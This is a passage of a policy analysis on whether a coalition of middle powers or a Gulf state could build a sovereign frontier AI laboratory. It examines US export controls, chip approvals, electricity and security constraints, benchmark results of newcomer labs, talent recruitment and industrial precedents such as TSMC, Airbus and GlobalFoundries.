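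The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the department exempted "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also rejected harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, and computing power for its research. Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

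Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). So a government request may have much the same effect as an order, without giving foreign customers a legal document to challenge.

Allied politicians concluded that their countries could lose access. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist French presidential candidate, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the G7 countries tried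 to negotiate a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's spending shows that allies will pay to duplicate something they already get from Washington. But a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model falls behind in months, so a sovereign laboratory would cost much more to maintain.

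### Permission to buy chips

The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and later extended the controls to countries that might pass the chips on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a plan that divided other countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes would have got almost nothing, and everyone else, including the Gulf states, would have faced a cap. The Trump administration cancelled the plan in May 2025, before its main rules took effect, and did not replace it.

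The Gulf states therefore have no published quota. They still depend on American approvals in late 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A ruler on good terms with the American president may get more chips than a fixed cap would allow, but could get far fewer under the next president.

In the best-known approvals, on 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it does not list, and that officials will monitor them continuously. It also says the approvals will promote "continued American AI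 dominance". A laboratory meant to end that dominance would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

Humain would need about 86 approvals of that size to buy the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan. The two approvals together cover 2.3 per cent of them. Still, 35,000 Blackwell chips roughly equal 80,000 H100s and could complete a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months, though the laboratory would have no chips left for experiments during the run.

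Humain's first Nvidia shipment arrived in late 2025, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. By early September 2026, government bodies and businesses were using its new Nvidia-based cloud service (TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026)). The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that a system built on AMD's chips was also running. In October Humain announced plans for another 27,000 Nvidia chips, with about 6,000 starting to arrive in late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027. The second batch still needs final agreements, and Humain has set aside about 15,000 of its chips, more than half of the 27,000, for an unnamed American client.

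Humain's longer-term plans are much bigger, but the reported figures vary. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* says the company expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, while Zawya gives up to 600,000 over three. Even the larger number is a fifth of Leicht's total, and some of those chips would be in the United States. Amazon also plans to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia could have a lot of computing on its territory, much of it controlled by American companies.

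### The coercion shield

Leicht finds it hard to believe that Washington would restrict its best models and then sell 3 million chips to a project meant to replace them. His first hope is Nvidia, which wants the business and has far more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Chips are also harder than models to present as dangerous in themselves, and many Americans might not take the project seriously enough to stop it.

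He does not trust this to last, so he adds a threat, which he calls the "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition, the members would withhold supplies that the American chip industry needs, such as ASML's machines, raw materials and, if the East Asian countries joined, memory. Nvidia cannot produce chips without these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to argue the coalition's case in Washington. The demand is also modest, because the United States would only have to let an American company continue a profitable trade.

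The threat is credible up to a point, but the coalition would feel a cut-off sooner than American customers would. It would stop receiving chips almost at once, whereas TSMC could keep supplying them using the EUV machines it already has. If ASML refused to deliver a new machine, the lost production might not show for a year or more. Refusing spare parts and repairs would work faster, but it would also disrupt the factories that make the coalition's chips. The first companies hurt would be in Taiwan and South Korea, whose help the coalition would want.

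A memory embargo would hurt Nvidia much sooner, because every AI chip needs memory. But most of that memory comes from South Korea, which Leicht expects to stay close to the United States. ASML also relies on a subsidiary in San Diego to develop and make light sources for its EUV machines, so Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by interrupting ASML's supplies.

Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet". It would use up most of the leverage middle powers have for negotiating access to American models. It also depends on the Americans feeling safely ahead and preferring to tolerate a European project rather than endanger their own chip supply. They might feel differently once the project started to succeed, so the shield would protect the first orders better than later ones, when the laboratory was close enough to the frontier to worry Washington.

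No Gulf state has anything comparable. Qatar is a major producer of helium, which chip factories use for cooling, but so is the United States, and a shortage would probably hurt South Korea and Taiwan first. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala has long been the main owner of the chip maker GlobalFoundries, but that company is based in the United States and does not make the most advanced processors. An oil embargo would hurt the whole world, including countries the Gulf state might want as customers, and would anger the power that protects it.

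The Gulf states have more leverage over Washington through offers than through threats. They can invest in American companies and provide them with land, buildings and electricity. Such offers have won licences for data centres that American companies help to run, and might win a few hundred thousand more chips. They seem much less likely to persuade Washington to equip a competitor.

### Electricity, buildings and drones

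The 5 to 6 gigawatts in Leicht's plan would be hard to connect by 2028 even if the chips were available. The Gulf is building quickly, but from a low base. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which begins with the Stargate UAE cluster, would eventually use 5 gigawatts. That is a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Only the first 0.2 gigawatts was due in 2026.

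In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the company building the campus, says workers had enclosed two 0.1-gigawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement. He says he has never seen a project of that size move so fast in about 30 years in the industry, but his job includes selling the space.

Humain aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030. The first target looks very optimistic. At its planned campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, 0.1 gigawatts is under construction and the first customer is expected in late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain's latest Nvidia order would need less than 0.1 gigawatts. The two countries together might reach one or two gigawatts by 2028 if work continues at a good pace, but tenants would use most of that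 capacity.

Europe's existing supercomputers include Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five EU gigafactories, which together would add at least 500,000 chips. At Leicht's ratio of chips to power, those chips would need about 0.8 to 1 gigawatt. The EU now plans seven sites, but they will probably not open until 2028 or 2029.

In Europe's established data-centre regions, such as those around Frankfurt and Dublin, connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Leicht would look for sites with spare power elsewhere, for example in Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, near French nuclear plants and in former industrial areas of Germany. He points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022. But Germans feared running out of heating at the time, and they would probably not feel the same urgency about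 a language model.

China has much less trouble with electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Most of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but the new capacity is still far more than Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts.

Data centres in the Gulf face a different risk, which is that a regional war could disable some of them even if others keep running. In March 2026, during the war involving Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power. Jasmin says Khazna's data centres stayed online. Construction of the new campus continued because much of the equipment was already on site.

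Iran also named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. Jasmin had said the campus was on schedule a month before that news, so this may no longer be true.

Spreading the chips across distant sites protects them but makes training a large model harder, because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between sites are slower than those inside one building. Developers can train across several sites, but a new laboratory would prefer not to learn how during its first big run. It would also have to persuade foreign researchers to live nearby. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment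 conference to the following year.

### China's attempt to do without consent

China is the only state seriously trying to build the whole supply chain itself. It still buys American chips when it can, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. Leicht says the United States hesitates to ban sales completely partly because it fears this would push China to develop its own chips faster. American allies have no comparable industry, so the United States could end up selling chips to China while refusing to sell to them.

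Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China an EUV machine, so SMIC uses older equipment and prints the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Huawei began shipping its Ascend 910C in large numbers in 2025. On a common measure, it has about 80 per cent of the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which was introduced three years earlier.

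Even that chip contained foreign parts. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding processor parts from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the 910C. China may find high-bandwidth memory as hard to replace as the processor, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

Huawei's own plans do not suggest that it will catch up soon. In September 2025 it announced a new chip for each of the next three years. The one planned for late 2028 should perform about 4 million billion calculations a second at the low precision that suits many AI tasks. Nvidia's B300, which Humain is already using, performs slightly more. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking thousands of slower chips into one system. This uses more electricity, which China can supply, but it also needs many more chips from SMIC, whose production is limited.

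A Chinese EUV machine would help with that. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China has a large semiconductor industry and has been working on such a machine for years, so no Gulf state could expect to build one faster.

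A Gulf state that bought Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's would get a small supply of slower chips and risk losing its Nvidia licences. Chinese developers want most of what Huawei can make, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

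## How newcomers to frontier AI have fared

A state with the money and the chips would still have to turn them into a good model. Several newcomers have tried this since 2023, some with tens of billions of dollars and others with very little. Their results are the best available evidence on whether money buys a place at the frontier.

The Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index compares models from different developers on one scale. Version 5, launched on 27 October, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Newer models have since raised the top score to 65.

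| Developer | Start | Money or chips | Latest score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | 2023 | Private investors, including Alibaba | 46 | 58 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2023 | A hedge fund's profits | 32 | 58 |
| xAI (United States) | 2023 | More than $40 billion raised by January 2026 | 31 | 58 |
| Mistral (France) | 2023 | About €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | 26 | 58 |
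| Meta (United States) | 2025, for its new laboratory | $72 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, company-wide | 48, on version 4.3 | 53, on version 4.3 |

Scores from different versions are not comparable because, as Raschka (2026) points out, they may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives it 31. The lower figure almost certainly comes from version 5, which has harder tests.

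The newcomers looked much closer to the lead before the change of version. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that xAI, Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai had all come within ten points of the leader. On version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. About 60 per cent of the new version relies on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for. The July scores probably overstated how close the newcomers were, perhaps because developers had trained their models for the public tests, or because the questions were too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

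### xAI led for a month

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The next year it filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 122 days, then doubled the number within months. In July 2025, 28 months after xAI was founded, its Grok 4 model ranked first on the index, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. So a newcomer with a rich owner who moved quickly has led the field at least once.

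OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 the following month, and xAI later fell far behind. By June 2026, xAI was renting its Memphis cluster to Anthropic. Leicht took this as a sign that companies near the frontier see no business case for being second-best.

He may have written xAI off too early. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put the August model level with OpenAI's best and two points behind Claude Opus 5, on the version of the index then in use. (SpaceX, xAI's new owner, calls the company SpaceXAI.) Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than the earlier Grok 4.3. Musk then predicted that the next version, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

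In November Musk was more modest, calling Claude Opus 5.5 a "masterpiece" that his unreleased Grok 4.8 would not match, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He expects Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no test results to support that.

xAI's money bought chips and speed, and twice brought it to the top or close to it. It did not keep the company there, or keep its leaders. At least half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. A sovereign wealth fund may still find the story encouraging, because Leicht's plan calls for about 35 times the computing power xAI had in Memphis when Grok 4 came out. But the frontier has moved a long way since then, and xAI did not need a foreign government's permission to buy its chips.

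### Meta paid for a second start

Meta had done AI research for a decade, but its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025 and the company largely started again. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, reportedly offering a few more than $200 million each. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

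The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By September, an updated Muse Spark scored 48 on version 4.3 of the index, five points behind the leaders, according to Artificial Analysis. A newer model, Muse Wonder, has the best score on one of the nine tests in version 5, though that test counts for only 5 per cent of the total. Muse Wonder also narrowly beat Anthropic's best model in the late-November Arena vote that IT之家 reported.

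Meta's spending produced a competitive laboratory in little more than a year. But Meta already had huge data centres, thousands of engineers and an advertising business that pays for them. A state laboratory offering the same salaries would have to build the rest while hiring. Even with those advantages, Meta was still behind in September on the broader measure.

Meta is also competing on price. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, and in November it released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks. A company without the best model can still sell a good one cheaply, but that would not help a state that wanted the best model for its own protection.

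### China's developers spent less

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on version 5, only four points below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and well above xAI's Grok 4.6. It beats every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. It is weaker on hard academic questions, with 37 per cent right against 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and on scientific research tasks, with 34 per cent against 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

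The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because Grok 4.6 is two months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, on the old version of the index, Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher than Kimi K3. But even equal scores would be a poor result for xAI, which has far more chips than Kimi's developer.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted sales to China. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that caused a stir around the start of 2025, on 2,048 chips in less than two months. DeepSeek's score of 32 is for V4.1 Flash, a model built to be cheap. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic charges $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

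Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo language model in April 2025 and later hired Luo Fuli, a researcher who had worked on DeepSeek's models. Its MiMo V2.6 Flash ranks thirtieth in Arena's vote on building web pages, a respectable result after a year and a half. Its score implies that users would prefer the top model about 74% of the time.

None of these three laboratories began as a state investment. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, private investors backed Moonshot, and Xiaomi is a listed company that can fund research from sales. Z.ai is the clearest case of a state-backed company close behind the frontier. Its GLM-5.3 has the same score as DeepSeek's model, and investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into the company in March 2025. Researchers from Tsinghua University had founded it six years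 earlier, and it could already build good models when the cities invested.

Chinese governments also help in other ways, such as by giving vouchers for computing time, so these companies are not purely private successes. But they are little evidence that a state can create a leading laboratory from nothing by paying for one.

### Mistral ran short of money

Three French researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded Mistral in April 2023. Within ten months the company was advertising its Mistral Large model as the second-best available to software developers, after OpenAI's GPT-4. It based this claim on a single test of general knowledge, but the result was still remarkable for such a young company.

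Mistral Large 4 now scores 26, less than half the leader's score. In Raschka's breakdown of the index's four categories, the model gets about 41 out of 100 for knowledge work but only 19 for coding and 13 for science. Coding and science are the skills a laboratory would most want from a model that helps build the next one.

The French state owns a share of Mistral through its investment bank, Bpifrance, but private investors supplied most of the money. By September 2025 Mistral had raised €2.8 billion, about what Anthropic now spends on computing in a month. Some of Mistral's decline may come from choosing to serve European businesses rather than chase the leaders, but the decline still supports Leicht's view that a good team without a frontier budget falls behind.

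### What state laboratories have achieved

No state-owned laboratory has ever led the world on a public test of general AI ability. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) came closest. Its Falcon 40B topped a ranking of open-weight models in mid-2023, and its Falcon 180B topped it that September. But the ranking did not include the best closed models, and GPT-4 was clearly better.

Falcon 180B was a serious effort for its time. TII used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once, for a total of about 7 million chip-hours. A standard rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens it learns from, and then by six:

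6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

TII reached the top of a minor ranking on a modest budget. At $2 per chip-hour, Falcon 180B would have cost about $14 million to train, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 26 times the computation used to train it. Abu Dhabi promised another $300 million for the open Falcon models in 2024, but TII did not try to keep its position and moved on to much smaller models, including one for Arabic.

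The emirate's AI university, MBZUAI, set up an institute for building large models in 2025, with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. That September it presented K2 Think as a small model that could compete with much larger ones. The university had built it on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich then argued that the tests behind the university's claims were flawed, partly because the training data included some of the test questions.

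Saudi Arabia's ALLaM has a narrower purpose, to work well in Arabic. The kingdom's data and AI authority built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2. Humain took over the project and in August 2025 launched a chat app with a 34-billion-parameter version, about 1 per cent the size of Kimi K3. Humain does not rely on ALLaM to reach the frontier, and has also bought shares in xAI.

South Korea's government is holding a competition instead of running a laboratory. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to share support worth about $390 million. The teams were to build models that reached 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, and the government would eliminate some of them along the way. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including Naver's, which had used parts of a Qwen model in a project meant to produce wholly Korean models.

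Leicht's project would spend South Korea's $390 million in just over a day. These programs are therefore a weak test of what a state could do with $500 billion. They do suggest that governments tend to settle for a cheaper goal, such as a model that works well in Arabic or a national supplier. The programs have also tended to start from someone else's model, which saves time but leaves the laboratory with less experience of training its own.

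### Hiring people who know the methods

Leicht would hire most of his engineers from the incumbents, because he values their knowledge as much as their intelligence. He calls such hiring "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". These engineers could help a newcomer skip many of the failed experiments that led to the incumbents' methods.

Leicht would begin with about seven founders from different member countries, each with a guaranteed package worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He suspects that many leading researchers from middle powers feel some loyalty to their home countries and would like a new challenge. The founders would then persuade others to join. Researchers choose projects largely by the leaders' judgement about which ideas will work and by the leaders' freedom to act on it.

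Anthropic is the best evidence for starting with researchers from established laboratories. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in Arena's vote. Anthropic and xAI are the only newcomers of the past five years to have led the field, and both began this way. DeepSeek came close without such researchers, hiring mainly young graduates of Chinese universities. But it could draw on published research, and the leaders now publish much less.

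Founders can also be hard to keep, as xAI found, and high pay does not solve the problem, because someone who already has a fortune in Anthropic shares can afford to leave a badly run project after a month. If a government wants a say in hiring, research or where the headquarters goes, the people it most needs may be the first to resign.

The word "legal" in Leicht's description also fits an American company better than a foreign state. California lets employees leave for a competitor and use their general experience. But under the US Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, under that law for taking documents about Google's AI computing systems while setting up a company in China. A researcher who took no documents would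 have much less to fear, but the line between experience and trade secrets is unclear enough to make a state-owned employer less attractive.

A Gulf laboratory could open an office in Silicon Valley, as MBZUAI did. Recruits would then not have to move to the Gulf, but more of the program would come under American law.

Leicht thinks time is running out for this kind of recruiting. Laboratories increasingly divide up their research, and as AI agents do more of it, fewer people will know the whole method. In a few years, hiring 3,000 former employees of the incumbents might bring in much less knowledge than it would today.

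### Working without the leaders' agents

A newcomer also needs AI agents to help build its models. Leicht expects these agents to make up most of a frontier developer's workforce in 2027, with people mainly supplying ideas and attending meetings. At first, a new laboratory would have to buy access to agents from its competitors, who might not sell it. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building frontier language models, and other developers may do the same.

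Leicht suggests a few ways around this. OpenAI might sign a large contract with the project to show that it treats competitors better than Anthropic does. The project could offer attractive terms for the first year or so, before Washington realised it might succeed. If it had enough chips, it could also offer to run some of the American agents itself, which would save their owner computing power. The problem would shrink once the project had a decent coding model.

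A newcomer can start from an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. That model is very good at command-line work, but open-weight models do less well on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. The best open-weight model passes 28 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks, the best open-weight model in October scored 13 per cent, about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's score.

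A laboratory that used only open-weight agents would therefore get useful help with routine programming but much less with research. Leicht is right to worry that this would slow it down. But Chinese developers have come fairly close to the frontier even though Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. They may have had more access than that rule allowed, since Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using fake accounts to copy its models' answers.

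### Is two years realistic?

Leicht's estimate of about two years from launch to a frontier model looks optimistic compared with these cases. xAI took 28 months to reach first place, and Anthropic took about three years. Meta already had nearly everything it needed and was still behind after 15 months.

xAI's timetable is the most useful comparison. Its first big cluster started up about 18 months after the company's founding, and Grok 4 followed ten months later. If Leicht's first large data centres took two years to build and the laboratory then worked as fast as xAI did, it would have a frontier model after nearly three years. Rented chips could shorten that, because researchers could start work before the data centres opened. American objections to the chip sales could make it much longer.

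Leicht's other forecast, that a rough model a few months behind the frontier would follow within months of the first clusters opening, looks more realistic. xAI released Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models at the time, about five months after its Memphis cluster started up.

This evidence comes from fewer than a dozen cases, and they are not independent, because researchers move between companies and Chinese developers learn from American models. Failures are also easy to overlook. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Apple could both afford a frontier laboratory, but neither has ever had the best model.

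The newcomers that succeeded did so when reaching the frontier cost less. When Claude 3 Opus took first place in 2024, Anthropic had raised less money in total than it now spends on computing in a quarter. No state-owned laboratory has led, but none is known to have had even 1 per cent of the budget Leicht proposes. Their record is a reason to doubt that governments will make a full-scale attempt, but it is weak evidence about whether such an attempt would succeed.

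## What state investors have achieved in high-risk technology

Governments have funded earlier efforts to catch up with the world's best in aircraft, computers and chips. In the six cases below, a few foreign companies dominated the technology, and private investors would not have taken the risk alone. TSMC and Airbus succeeded, GlobalFoundries and Japan's Fifth Generation project fell short of their goals, and it is too early to judge Rapidus or China's chip funds.

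| Venture | Start | Who ran it | Position at the start | First customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 1970 | French and German aircraft makers | American companies built most of the world's airliners | Air France and Lufthansa, both state-owned |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | Researchers from a state laboratory and computer companies | Strong in hardware, behind the United States in software | None |
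| TSMC (Taiwan) | 1987 | A former Texas Instruments executive | About two generations behind | Philips and small chip designers |
| GlobalFoundries (Abu Dhabi) | 2009 | Managers from AMD | About a year behind Intel | AMD |
| China's chip funds | 2014 | Officials and a state-backed management company | About four years behind TSMC in processors | Chinese electronics companies |
| Rapidus (Japan) | 2022 | Veterans of the Japanese chip industry | More than ten years behind | No large customer yet |

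### TSMC and Airbus took thirty years

Taiwan had been paying for chip research for a decade before it founded TSMC. In 1976 its government laboratory, ITRI, licensed an outdated manufacturing process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. ITRI later hired Morris Chang from the American chip industry, and a minister asked him to start a company. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. Philips contributed $58 million, production technology and patent licences in exchange for 27.5 per cent of the shares. The state took about 48 per cent, which on the same terms would have cost roughly $100 million, and pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to buy the rest.

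Chang decided that TSMC would make only chips that other companies designed. Many of those chips did not need the newest process, so TSMC could earn money while still two generations behind. It paid for later factories largely out of its earnings. The state let Chang run the company and gradually sold most of its shares in TSMC. TSMC did not pass Intel until around 2018.

Airbus, the model for Leicht's AI project, relied on launch aid. Under launch aid, a government lends a company part of the cost of developing a new aircraft, and the company repays the loan with a charge on each one it delivers. If few sell, the state does not get its money back. Leicht also fears that coalition members will defect, as Britain did from Airbus. The British government pulled out in 1969, before Airbus had built anything, and Britain became a full partner only ten years later.

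State airlines bought the first Airbus aircraft, but in the mid-1970s the company went more than a year with almost no new orders. It then lent four aircraft to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines, free for six months, and Eastern ordered 23. Airbus first took more orders than Boeing in 1999. The World Trade Organization later found that launch aid had broken its rules, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

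### Abu Dhabi and GlobalFoundries

The closest precedent for a Gulf state buying its way to the frontier is Abu Dhabi's investment in GlobalFoundries. Chipmakers name each generation of chip technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser and usually better chip. Each generation costs more to develop than the one before.

In October 2008 AMD, Intel's smaller rival, agreed to put its factories into a new company co-owned with the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), an arm of the Abu Dhabi government. ATIC would pay $2.1 billion for its stake, including $700 million to AMD, and would invest another $3.6 billion to $6 billion over five years (AMD, 2008). The new company also took over about $1.1 billion of AMD's debt (AMD, 2009).

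GlobalFoundries started with most of what a newcomer normally lacks. It got about 3,000 of AMD's employees, and AMD's head of manufacturing became its chief executive. It joined an IBM-led research alliance working on the next few generations of chips. AMD promised to have GlobalFoundries make its processors, with few exceptions. ATIC had half the board seats and described its business as making investments that need "patient capital".

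The American body that screens foreign investments for security risks also let the deal go ahead, according to AMD's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) Clears Path*. But GlobalFoundries had its headquarters in Silicon Valley and its factories in Germany and, later, New York State and Singapore. It never built the factories in Abu Dhabi that AMD's announcement had mentioned as a possibility. The emirate therefore owned advanced chip factories but could hardly have relied on them in a dispute with Washington.

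GlobalFoundries soon needed more money than Abu Dhabi had promised. In 2009 ATIC bought Chartered, a chipmaker in Singapore, for about $1.8 billion and merged it into GlobalFoundries. By 2014 GlobalFoundries' own 14-nanometre process was so late that it licensed Samsung's. The next year IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. Even AMD, its guaranteed customer, wanted to be free to use other manufacturers, and in 2016 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $100 million for this, plus a fee on some chips it bought elsewhere.

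On 27 August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometre program on hold indefinitely (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive said that fewer customers were designing chips for the most advanced processes. The chief technology officer, Gary Patton, explained to Moore in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”* that research costs were rising, returns were falling and the company had to become profitable. It had already installed two EUV machines, which Patton thought it would probably sell.

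AMD announced at the same time that TSMC would make its 7-nanometre products, according to a statement reproduced by SemiWiki. It is not clear whether AMD's departure led GlobalFoundries to stop or resulted from that decision. AMD had already shown a 7-nanometre chip made by TSMC that June, so it was at least not relying on GlobalFoundries alone. IBM had to find another manufacturer for its next processors and later sued GlobalFoundries.

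It is unclear how much Abu Dhabi lost. When GlobalFoundries listed in 2021, it told investors that it had invested over $23 billion since 2009, some of which may have come from lenders, customers and subsidies. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that had taken over ATIC's stake, sold shares for $1.1 billion and kept an 89.4 per cent stake worth about $22 billion at the listing price. If Mubadala had supplied the whole $23 billion, it would have got its money back but earned almost nothing on it in twelve years. SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO* claims that Mubadala lost over $22.4 billion. That could be true only if Mubadala had put in about twice the $23 billion, so the figure probably leaves out the value of the shares it still held.

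Giving up looked sensible in 2018. Patton expected older types of chip to still make up about three-quarters of the market in 2022. The AI boom has since made the most advanced chips enormously profitable, which suggests that Abu Dhabi gave up a few years too early. But TSMC makes most of that profit, and Intel, which kept pursuing advanced chips, lost $7 billion in its manufacturing business in 2023 alone.

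GlobalFoundries' $23 billion would fund Leicht's project for only about ten weeks, so the case does not show what a Gulf state could achieve with far more money. GlobalFoundries had experienced managers, a ready customer, American approval and a start close behind the leader, but these were not enough when each new generation of chip technology cost more and the company was losing money.

### Japan's bet on a different kind of computer

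Japan's trade ministry spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million at the time, on the Fifth Generation project between 1982 and 1992. It planned to overtake the Americans with a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, an approach many researchers then considered the best route to AI. Kazuhiro Fuchi, from a state laboratory, led a team of young researchers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi.

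The team built working prototypes with hundreds of processors. But ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that standard workstations could soon run similar programs nearly as well, at a much lower price. Few people outside the project knew its programming language, and the companies that had lent the researchers saw little in it that they could sell. The ministry released the software for free in 1992.

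The project trained many good computer scientists and ended roughly on schedule, so it was not an especially wasteful failure. The ministry's mistake was to choose a technical approach ten years in advance. A state that copied the incumbents' methods, as Leicht proposes, would avoid the risk of choosing the wrong approach. Europe's EFAI laboratory, which wants to go "beyond large language models", accepts that risk, but its budget is small enough that being wrong would not be a disaster.

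### Rapidus and China's chip funds

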